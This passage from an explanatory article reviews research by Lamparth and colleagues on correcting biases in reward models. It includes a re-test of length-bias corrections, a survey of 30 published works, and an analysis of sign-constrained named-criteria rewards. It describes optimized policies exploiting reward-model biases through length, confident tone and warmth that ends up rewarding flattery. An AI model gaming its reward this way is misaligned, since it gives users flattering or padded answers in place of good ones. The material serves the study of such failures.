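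The theorem shows that audit scores can fail completely, but not that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results from reinforcement learning. A benchmark like this is useful for rejecting poor reward models, but it is too coarse to show that a particular correction worked.

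The proof also holds only if the audit responses come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If they are sampled from that policy and $\beta$ is known, a developer can estimate how the trained policy will behave by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. This works poorly when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces, because weighting can't account for responses missing from the audit.

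### Measuring the optimized policy

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and every spurious feature on the answers of both policies, before and after the correction. The proof is short because exactly these quantities define the outcomes. In practice, developers can use the theorem to decide what to measure and where.

They recommend doing best-of-n sampling or a short training run from at least two starting policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with the change in quality. They also recommend reporting the spread of reward scores before and after the correction, to reveal any change of scale.

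The answer depends on which features are measured. If Lamparth and colleagues had not measured confidence in their experiment, the run with the larger penalty would have looked like overcorrection, since accuracy fell and sycophancy did not change. The answer depends just as much on the measure of quality, since the same run shows no loss on MMLU alone. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge the first limit, saying that a clean result rules out substitution only among the features measured. Automated searches for biases can add features to the list, but they find them on fixed sets of responses, so the developer still has to measure each one on the optimized policy.

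When no program can check a quality, people or a judge must rate it, and their ratings are an imperfect measure of true quality. If the judge favors confident answers, it may rate an overconfident policy as an improvement, and a harmful substitution will then look like a contaminated success.

The test compares averages, so it also misses a correction that makes half the answers more confident and the other half less confident. Testing many features makes false alarms more likely. If ten independent features are each tested at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance that at least one appears to have changed is about 40%. Lamparth and colleagues chose not to adjust for this because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution.

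### Published corrections under the same test

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two corrections for length bias on the five reward models from the earlier bias study: the calibration by Huang and colleagues and the removal of an activation direction. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the corrected reward models chose among them. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, and from GSM8K.

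Calibration reduced the measure it targets, the average size of the correlation between length and score across all AlpacaEval prompts together, from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection happens among answers to the same prompt, and there the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The win rate below is the length-adjusted share of AlpacaEval comparisons in which the corrected model's choice beat the uncorrected model's choice.

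| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
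| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt, three of the four newer models preferred longer ones before calibration, and all four preferred shorter ones afterward. On GSM8K, all five models preferred longer answers after calibration. The example of the easy and the hard question illustrates this kind of damage.

Removing the direction did better on average than calibration. It raised the win rate for four of the five models and increased average accuracy on GSM8K from 62.1% to 62.8%, while calibration lowered that accuracy to 61.2%. However, the size of the remaining bias is a poor guide to whether a correction helped. Removing the direction eliminated most of the AllenAI model's remaining link between length and score, but the chosen answers won only 46.2% of the time, the worst result in the table. Calibration left Skywork-Qwen-0.6B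 with the strongest length bias of all, yet its choices improved slightly.

This comparison may be somewhat unfair to calibration. Lamparth and Fein helped develop the rival method, and they ran calibration at its standard strength, although the strength is adjustable and Huang and colleagues had found that a higher setting worked best on RewardBench. Calibration's win rates are also all within two percentage points of 50%. The re-test measured only length, so it cannot show whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection.

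In five of the 30 published works surveyed on correcting reward biases, quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of the five the evidence comes from the re-test. Twelve others reported better answers from the optimized policy but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13, including the information-theoretic method, did not measure or isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers. None of the 30 measured confidence on the optimized policy.

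Many of these corrections may work despite the missing evidence. The clearest failures come from balancing the training data so that long and short answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues found that this lowered a reward model's accuracy on one dataset from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Bu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a reward model built this way. Its answers shrank to 125 tokens, from 198 before training. An AI judge preferred its answers in 25% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and preferred the uncorrected policy's answers in 45%.

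### Rewards built from named criteria

Another approach is to avoid the hidden preference. A developer can score each response on named criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and sycophancy, and add up the scores using weights that anyone can read. The developer can also fix the sign of each weight, so that accuracy can only raise the reward and sycophancy can only lower it.

Naming a criterion does not ensure that its weight has the right sign. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), which uses named criteria, sycophancy received a positive weight until a constraint ruled that out. Such a result is to be expected whenever the weights are fitted to the choices of raters who like agreement. The mistake is visible as a number and can be corrected directly, which is an advantage over an ordinary reward model.

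A constraint that forbids a positive weight on sycophancy can leave it unpenalised. If the data favour a positive weight, the best-fitting permitted weight is zero. The sycophancy criterion then has no effect on the reward, unless the developer sets a minimum penalty.

Other criteria can also pick up the weight that the forbidden criterion would have had. Suppose raters' scores rise by 0.3 for each standard deviation of sycophancy, and warmth, which is also on the list, has a correlation of 0.6 with sycophancy and no effect of its own. With both weights free, a linear fit gives sycophancy a weight of 0.3 and warmth a weight of zero. With sycophancy held at zero, it gives warmth $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$. A policy can now raise its reward by sounding warm, and if its warm answers also tend to be flattering, it will flatter more. This is bias substitution again, although someone reading the weights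 could see that warmth was now rewarded.

Lamparth and colleagues describe two experiments that suggest naming the criteria does not solve the problem of balancing them. Wu and colleagues (2023) used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. When they gave relevance more weight, answers became shorter and scored lower on the other two. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on written lists of criteria, in which items met by including something in the answer carried 90% of the weight. Longer answers satisfied more of these items. Judges who did not see the lists rated the trained policy higher than the original only on completeness, and lower on factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. That result comes from a single training run.

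A model also has to score each criterion, and its errors can be as structured as those of any other reward model. If the model that scores accuracy gives higher scores to answers with a confident tone, a positive weight on accuracy also rewards confidence, and constraining the signs of the weights will not prevent this.
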